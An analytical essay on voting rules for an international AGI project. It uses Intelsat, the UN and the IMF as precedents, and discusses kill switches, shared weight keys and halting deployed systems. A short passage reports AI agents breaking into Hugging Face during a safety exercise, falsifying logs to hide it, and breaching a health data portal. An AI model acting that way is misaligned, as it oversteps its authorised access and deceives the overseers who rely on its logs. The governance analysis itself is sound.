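In the early 1960s the United States wanted a worldwide satellite telephone and television system, partly to compete with the Soviet Union for the goodwill of developing countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build it with other countries. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that founded Intelsat. They invested in the system together, and COMSAT managed it.

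Votes in Intelsat followed each country's expected use of the satellites, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The United States made the most international calls and could also count long domestic ones, such as those to Hawaii. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) puts the initial American share at 60.1 percent. The true figure was probably nearer 61 percent, because the American share could not fall below 50.5 percent. Newcomers could take at most 17 percent of the votes, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion, and that would have reduced a 60.1 percent share to 49.9 percent.

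The Europeans accepted these terms because they could not yet build a rival system, but they obtained a promise to renegotiate. A committee had to report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference. Members aimed to have the new terms in force by January 1970. Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink by then, which would give the Europeans more bargaining power. Forethought reports that the American negotiators knew this and wanted the interim terms to last as long as possible.

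It made sense for the United States to accept a temporary majority, because it wanted to move quickly and cared most about decisions members would make in the first few years. The American telephone company AT&T favoured satellites in medium orbits, which needed expensive ground stations and would have served mainly rich countries. The American government preferred satellites in a higher orbit that stay above the same point on the earth, so that simpler ground stations could use them. The United States used its majority for this choice, the most important one, before giving the majority up. Intelsat adopted the higher-orbit satellites and reached all the inhabited continents in 1969.

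The renegotiation began in February 1969. About a year later, Japan and Australia proposed a compromise that became the basis for the final text, which members agreed on in May 1971. The permanent agreements took effect in February 1973, three years late. They capped the American share of the votes at 40 percent, however much the country used the system. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979. A new assembly gave every member state one vote, although bodies with weighted votes still controlled most of the business. Members could also set up regional satellite systems under certain conditions, which the interim terms had not allowed.

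A fixed date alone does not explain this result, since the UN Charter also set a date, 1955, for reconsidering its terms, and nothing came of it. One difference is that the Charter only required the Assembly to consider holding a conference, while Intelsat's founders had promised to negotiate a new agreement and had settled some of its principles in advance.

But the United States could have refused. The interim terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them, and the new agreements needed the consent of members with two-thirds of the investment shares. The United States held more than half of those shares. It gave way because it needed the other members. They had to build or allow the ground stations, their telephone companies were Intelsat's customers, and the Europeans were becoming able to launch their own system. The permanent members of the Security Council have no comparable reason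 to give up their vetoes, since the other states have stayed in the UN without that concession.

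## What do these precedents suggest for an agreement on transformative AI?

Governments now hold talks about the most powerful AI systems, but the United States and China are not discussing an institution like the UN or Intelsat. Researchers have proposed most of the detailed voting rules. One proposal follows Intelsat closely and gives the United States a majority of the votes.

### Official talks in late 2026

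Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". It was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

The agenda is modest. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement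 from the meeting contains this promise. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would be held on 27 November.

None of this requires a voting rule, because each government can decide for itself when to send a warning, and any joint decision by two governments needs both to agree. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

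China has gone further with other partners. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed a treaty in Shanghai to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the organisation's aims and headquarters but not how its members will vote. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, and China's legislature approved the treaty on 6 November (Beijing Daily).

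China and the United States also disagree about what kind of institution they want. China would give the UN the central role (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### A 52 percent share

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of democracies jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The note is tentative, and its author expects to be wrong about many of the specifics.

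The project would have nine founders. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the production of advanced chips. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project, and their votes would be weighted by their equity.

| Holder | Share of equity | Can it vote? |
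|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10% | Not specified |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries can, companies can't |

A country in good standing is one that stays outside but agrees not to train such models itself.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. On any of the usual power indices, it would have 100 percent of the power over these decisions.

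Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include which company to hire, what principles to train into the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to amend the treaty. The United States can block any of them, because all the other members together have at most 48 percent of the votes. To pass one, it needs another 14.7 percent. The nine founders together have 67 percent, a third of a percentage point more than they need. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares and one of them objected, the rest would have 65.1 percent and would need votes from members that aren't founders.

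The founder requirement gives the smaller founders much more influence than their votes do. Any four of them, with 7.5 percent of the votes between them, could block a major decision, because only five founders would be left to approve it.

However, this requirement appears only in the body of Forethought's note. The draft treaty in the appendix requires two-thirds of the votes and doesn't mention the founders. Under that text, the United States could get the 14.7 percent it needs from later buyers, such as Gulf states that want American chips, and pass a major decision even if every other founder opposed it. The omission may be a slip, but a Canadian or Dutch negotiator should check for the requirement first.

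Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a project that the United States would run from day to day, with other countries having meaningful influence over only a small number of decisions. It argues that this would make the project easier for Washington to accept and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

Much then depends on which decisions count as major. Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations, but the draft treaty's list of major decisions includes neither these approvals nor changes to the limit. If both are ordinary matters, the United States could approve its own companies' training runs and refuse everyone else's. The draft also doesn't specify who settles disputes over whether a decision is major. If an ordinary vote settles them, the United States could classify decisions as it liked, much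 as the permanent members of the Security Council could with the double veto.

### When companies own shares

Companies could buy some of the 23 percent set aside for later buyers, but they could not vote. Forethought doesn't say whether their shares would still count towards the total when members calculate a majority. The table shows what happens if only voting shares count.

| Who buys the 23% | Do countries in good standing vote? | US share of votes | All nine founders' share |
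|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| Countries | No | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| Companies | Yes | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Companies | No | 77.6% | 100% |

If companies bought the whole 23 percent, the United States alone would have more than two-thirds of the votes. If countries in good standing could not vote, companies would need to buy only 12 percent for this to happen.

The same problem could arise on the first day, because the project would sell this equity in stages. Before the first sale, the United States would have either 67.5 or 77.6 percent of the votes, depending on whether countries in good standing could vote. During this period, the project would probably choose its contractor and write the first principles for its AI. Only the founder requirement would then restrain the United States, and the draft treaty omits it. Under the draft, the United States could even amend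 the treaty alone.

Suppose instead that companies' shares do count towards the total. If companies own the full 23 percent and countries in good standing can't vote, members can cast only 67 percent of the votes. A major decision needs 66.7 percent, so any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block it. Whether companies' shares count is unstated, but the answer could let the United States decide everything or give New Zealand a veto.

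Intelsat avoided this difficulty by requiring the American votes plus a fixed percentage from other members. An AI project could similarly require two-thirds of all votes and a majority of the votes held by countries other than the United States. This suggestion is an inference from Intelsat's history, not a proposal by Forethought.

### Shares on the market, or a ban

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving development to companies whose shares investors around the world could buy. Each company's home government would regulate it. Votes would depend on financial stake, as they do at the IMF, but no treaty would fix each country's share, so a country that grew richer could buy more.

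This model would avoid decades of argument over a formula, but it would not remove the privilege of the strongest state. If the company were American, the US government could overrule its shareholders by law without owning any shares. Foreign shareholders could sell, and in Daßler and colleagues' model a right to leave protects weaker members. But selling would get them only money, and they might have wanted a say over the technology.

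In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligent AI, published a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would stop very large training runs. Under such a ban, the limits would stay in place if members couldn't agree on whether to relax them, whereas a disagreement among members of Forethought's project could leave a system running.

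### Which states does an agreement need?

In 1945 the great powers argued that the UN could not keep the peace without them. Whether the same argument works for AI depends on what the agreement is for, because a project to build AI needs members that can supply money, chips, electricity and researchers, while a ban has to include every country that could break it.

Forethought chose its founders mainly with construction in mind, and some of them would have unusual sources of power. The Netherlands has a small army and a medium-sized economy, but the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Forethought suggests that supply-chain countries could bargain by threatening to withhold such equipment or sell it to China. Yet if the eight smaller founders divided their 15 percent equally, the Netherlands would have less than 2 percent of the votes. The founder requirement,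 which counts each founder equally, would better reflect its importance.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but Forethought would not make it a founder, because it wants to improve the chances that China will join. The project would depend on a supplier with little say in how the project is run. The first IMF quotas are a loose precedent, since they put China above France for political reasons.

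China would not be a founder either, because Forethought assumes that the United States would refuse to include it. China could buy shares later, but even the entire 23 percent would be too little to block a major decision. It would also have to stop training its own most advanced models without the project's approval. The Soviet Union declined similar terms in the 1940s, at the IMF and in the Baruch Plan. McGuire thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe that it can catch up, so its government probably expects to do fairly well outside the project.

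There is still a reasonable case for starting without China. A smaller group can agree faster, and Intelsat succeeded without the Soviet Union, whose rival system remained small. But the Soviet system did not harm Intelsat's customers, whereas a Chinese AI project with poor safety precautions could endanger everyone. A coalition that excluded China could still build AI, but it could hardly limit AI development worldwide. Forethought itself lists racing or conflict among the risks of leaving China out.

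It is also unclear whether 52 percent of the votes would persuade the United States to join. Forethought argues that partners would share the costs, provide researchers and secure the supply of chips. Its paper *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* also argues that the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites. But the Senate never voted on the revised Law of the Sea convention, even though it guaranteed the United States a seat, and in his remarks in Shenzhen, Trump ruled out much less than he would have to under this project.

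For this reason, Forethought considers two views American leaders might take of AI. If they think it will matter about as much as electricity, sharing the cost will be one of the main attractions of a project. If they expect AI to improve itself extremely quickly, they will accept greater costs, and other governments, fearing the loss of all their power, may make threats that now seem far-fetched. Forethought thinks American leaders are more likely to take the first view, but that a project is more likely if they take the second.

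The other founders would probably accept poor terms, since the alternative might be an American project in which they had no say. Gruber calls this "go-it-alone power", and it means we could not infer from their signing that the project had made them better off. The draft treaty has no exit clause. Even if it had one, a member that left would lose its influence and the right to buy advanced chips. In Daßler and colleagues' model, the dominant member can take more from the others when leaving would hurt them more, so the other founders would have an even greater need for a reliable veto over major decisions. This is also an inference, since the model was not designed for AI.

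### Blocking a launch and blocking a halt

When members can't agree, the existing terms apply. At the Security Council, an aid route closed because its mandate needed renewal, while the sanctions on Iraq continued because they had no end date. For an AI agreement, it matters whether a system stays off until members approve it or stays on until they agree to stop it.

Under Forethought's voting rule, deploying a model is a major decision, so any four of the smaller founders could prevent it. They would have much less power after the launch, because the United States could keep a deployed system running against the votes of all the other members. If halting the system were also a major decision, the United States could block a halt. If it were an ordinary decision, the United States could order a halt, but the other members together would be two percentage points short of the majority needed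 to do so.

Members could change this by approving a system for only a short time. If permission to operate lasted 90 days and each renewal counted as a major decision, four founders could end it by refusing to renew. The Security Council's experience suggests this rule but also shows its risk. Russia used repeated renewals there to cut the number of aid crossings into Syria from four to one, and a founder could similarly demand favours every 90 days in return for its support.

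Switching a system off is not always safe either. By the time members disagreed, hospitals or electricity networks might depend on it. It might be protecting computer networks against attack, or a rival might be about to overtake it. The case for making it easy to halt is strongest early on, when little depends on the system and nobody yet knows how it behaves. Forethought highly values the ability to stop development during very fast progress, even if each pause lasts only a few months.

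Its design does include another way to stop a system, because the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to a kill switch in every data centre. The note doesn't specify whether one leader could use it alone, which makes a large difference. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 50 percent chance of recognising a real danger in time and a 5 percent chance of acting on a false alarm. If they judge independently, the results are as follows.

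| Founders needed to halt the system | Chance of stopping a real danger | Chance of stopping for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8% | 37% |
| Three | 91% | 0.8% |
| Six | 25% | About one in a million |

On these invented figures, requiring three founders looks far better than requiring one or six. Real governments would rely on many of the same tests and advisers, so they would often be right or wrong together, and the differences between the rows would be smaller. But the example gives a reason to set the threshold for halting something dangerous well below the two-thirds of founders that would be sensible for launching it.

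Evatt's objection in 1945 to "a veto on a talking match" also applies here. An investigation into strange behaviour by an AI system is not on Forethought's list of major decisions, so the United States might be able to refuse one by itself. If any founder could order a test, and the project had to give all of them the results, the United States would lose little of its control over development, and the other founders would have better evidence when deciding whether to stop a system. Stalin gave up the veto over discussion but kept it over action, and an American government might accept a similar bargain.

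### Fixed shares and moving power

The balance of power has shifted a good deal in the eighty years since the UN's founders fixed which states hold vetoes. AI could change it much faster. In Forethought's more extreme scenario, an economy might double every year. If American output doubled annually for five years while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent a year, the American share of world output would rise from about 26 percent to about 91 percent.

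A fixed 52 percent of the votes would then greatly understate American power. The United States would gain much less from the project compared with acting alone, and might stop respecting votes it lost. If China or another outsider made the breakthrough instead, 52 percent would overstate American power, and the project would have lost much of its value to the other members. Nobody can choose the right share now because nobody knows whether it will prove too low or too high.

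Forethought proposes making the first terms temporary. Members would agree on permanent ones within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. This follows Intelsat, whose members replaced their interim terms as the American lead was shrinking.

With AGI, bargaining power could shift in the opposite direction from Intelsat. Five years after the project succeeded, the United States might no longer need Dutch machines or British researchers, because AI could help it replace both. The smaller founders would have the most to offer before AGI and perhaps very little by the time set for renegotiation. This difference, which Forethought's note does not discuss, gives them a strong reason to settle as much as possible at the start.

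They could instead tie a review to measurable progress in AI. Forethought's series includes such a plan, in which the United States would pause the most advanced development for a month once AI crossed agreed thresholds, and would invite other countries to draft treaties. Governments could use that month to choose between finished drafts, but they could hardly write one from scratch. Van der Merwe and Hadshar found that most of the work on the UN Charter was done before the San Francisco conference. An American planning subcommittee had met 45 times in nine months just to produce a preliminary draft for Roosevelt.

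### Votes, keys and data centres

Unlike the UN, which has no army that a permanent member could seize, an AI project would own a system that might be worth more than any army. Half of the project's computing power would be on American territory, so if the United States lost an important vote, it could use soldiers or a court order to seize the data centres there and carry on alone.

Besides the kill switches, Forethought proposes to guard against this danger by encrypting the model's weights, the numbers that a company produces by training a model and that anyone would need to run it. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and at least six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could use them. Cryptographers already have methods that let any six holders recover a secret while five learn nothing. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes but would still need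 five other founders to unlock the model.

This protection works best while the model is in storage. To run a model, a computer normally has to decrypt its weights, and whoever controls the building may then be able to copy them. So once six founders had agreed to a deployment, their parts might no longer protect them. Forethought proposes the scheme only "if technically feasible", which may depend on whether engineers can build chips that keep the weights secret even from the government that owns the premises.

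The keys could also conflict with the votes. If each ordinary use of the model required fresh approval from six founders, four founders could block work that the United States was entitled to order alone. If one approval allowed unlimited use, the keys would give founders little control afterward. Members could make approvals expire, which would also provide the time limit on deployment. The United States would lose some daily control, so it might ask for more votes or a larger share of the profits in return.

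Dispersing the data centres would also protect the other founders, by leaving half of the computing power on their territory if the project collapsed. The American consultants who planned international control of atomic energy in 1946 wanted to spread plants among several countries for the same reason. But eight governments would have to combine their half quickly, and without the model weights they would have only the hardware. A kill switch might slow down an American seizure, but American engineers could probably disconnect it if they had enough time alone in the data centre.

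These devices are still worth having. They would make a seizure slower and more obvious, giving the other members time to cut off supplies of chip-making equipment or appeal to American courts and voters. They could not physically prevent a determined government from taking what was on its soil.

Voting to punish the offender would be harder still. Enforcement is a major decision, so the United States could block any measure against itself. Roosevelt's advisers originally proposed that parties to a dispute abstain from Security Council votes on it, but the draft treaty has no such rule for an accused member. Adding one might let the other founders declare a violation openly, which could matter to allies and the public. But as Zaidi and Dafoe pointed out about the Baruch Plan, somebody would still have to confront the strongest member, and a vote would not make that much easier.

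### The companies that build the system

At San Francisco, governments controlled the armies they were bargaining over. But most advanced AI belongs to companies, and governments often know less about it than the companies do. Forethought's proposed project would keep private firms at the centre by hiring one or more of them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI.

The US–China incident channel already faces this problem. A government can't warn another about an incident until it finds out about it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. In one such incident in July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later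 said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

A contractor would have similar influence in a joint project. Its staff would design many of the tests, write the reports that members read before voting, and know which alternatives were practical. If they told members that a pause would set the project back by a year, the smaller founders might have no way to check. COMSAT had a comparable advantage as Intelsat's manager, a role it lost under the permanent terms. IMF staff can similarly influence loans by deciding which terms to propose.

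Forethought reduces the companies' formal power by denying them votes and making the choice of contractor a major decision. Other countries could therefore refuse a company that seemed too close to Washington. But once a company had worked on the project for several years, replacing it might be so expensive that members would put up with almost anything it did. Hiring two companies to check each other's work would help, although it would also give more people access to a dangerous system. The smaller founders might do better to use their 15 percent to secure independent testers who answered to them than to gain another seat on the board. These remedies are inferences from Intelsat and the IMF.

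Unlike the founders of the UN and the IMF, the founders of an AI agreement would also have to consider that members might vote unanimously to stop a system and be unable to stop it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they were. To reduce this risk, Forethought's draft treaty calls for extensive testing before anyone deploys a model, but no distribution of votes can make up for testing that fails.

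### Mistakes that a later vote can't undo

Members of the Security Council can later approve a measure they vetoed, although the delay may have led to many deaths. The IMF can raise a quota that was too small, as it did for France in 1946. But some decisions about AI could not be reversed. If the project published a model's weights, anyone could copy them, and members could not get them back by voting again.

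Forethought already treats the release of model weights as a major decision, but it uses the same two-thirds rule for less permanent ones, such as whether a non-member is in good standing. Members could instead set the threshold according to how hard a mistake would be to reverse. They might require approval from eight of the nine founders to publish model weights, six to begin a trial deployment and three to suspend it. The United States could still block the first two with its share of the vote, but not the third. It would probably resist this, and might agree only if an ordinary vote could restart the system after 30 days. The smaller founders would then have a month to persuade the American government or public, which is much less than a veto but more than the vote alone would give them.

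The voting rules may also turn out to be a mistake. Under Forethought's proposal, amending the treaty is a major decision, so the United States could keep its 52 percent for as long as it liked. The promise to agree on permanent terms does not solve this. Intelsat's interim terms remained in force until members replaced them, and the draft treaty has no provision for what happens if its deadline passes without agreement.

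The founders could write that outcome into the treaty. For instance, the American share might fall automatically to 40 percent, the cap that Intelsat eventually adopted, unless members agreed on something else. Delay would then work against the United States. An American government would be reluctant to sign such a clause, but it might do so if, like its predecessor in 1964, it cared most about speed and the decisions of the first few years. By the time the fallback took effect, however, the United States might be able to take the system and leave, so the fallback would have to make staying better for it than going alone.
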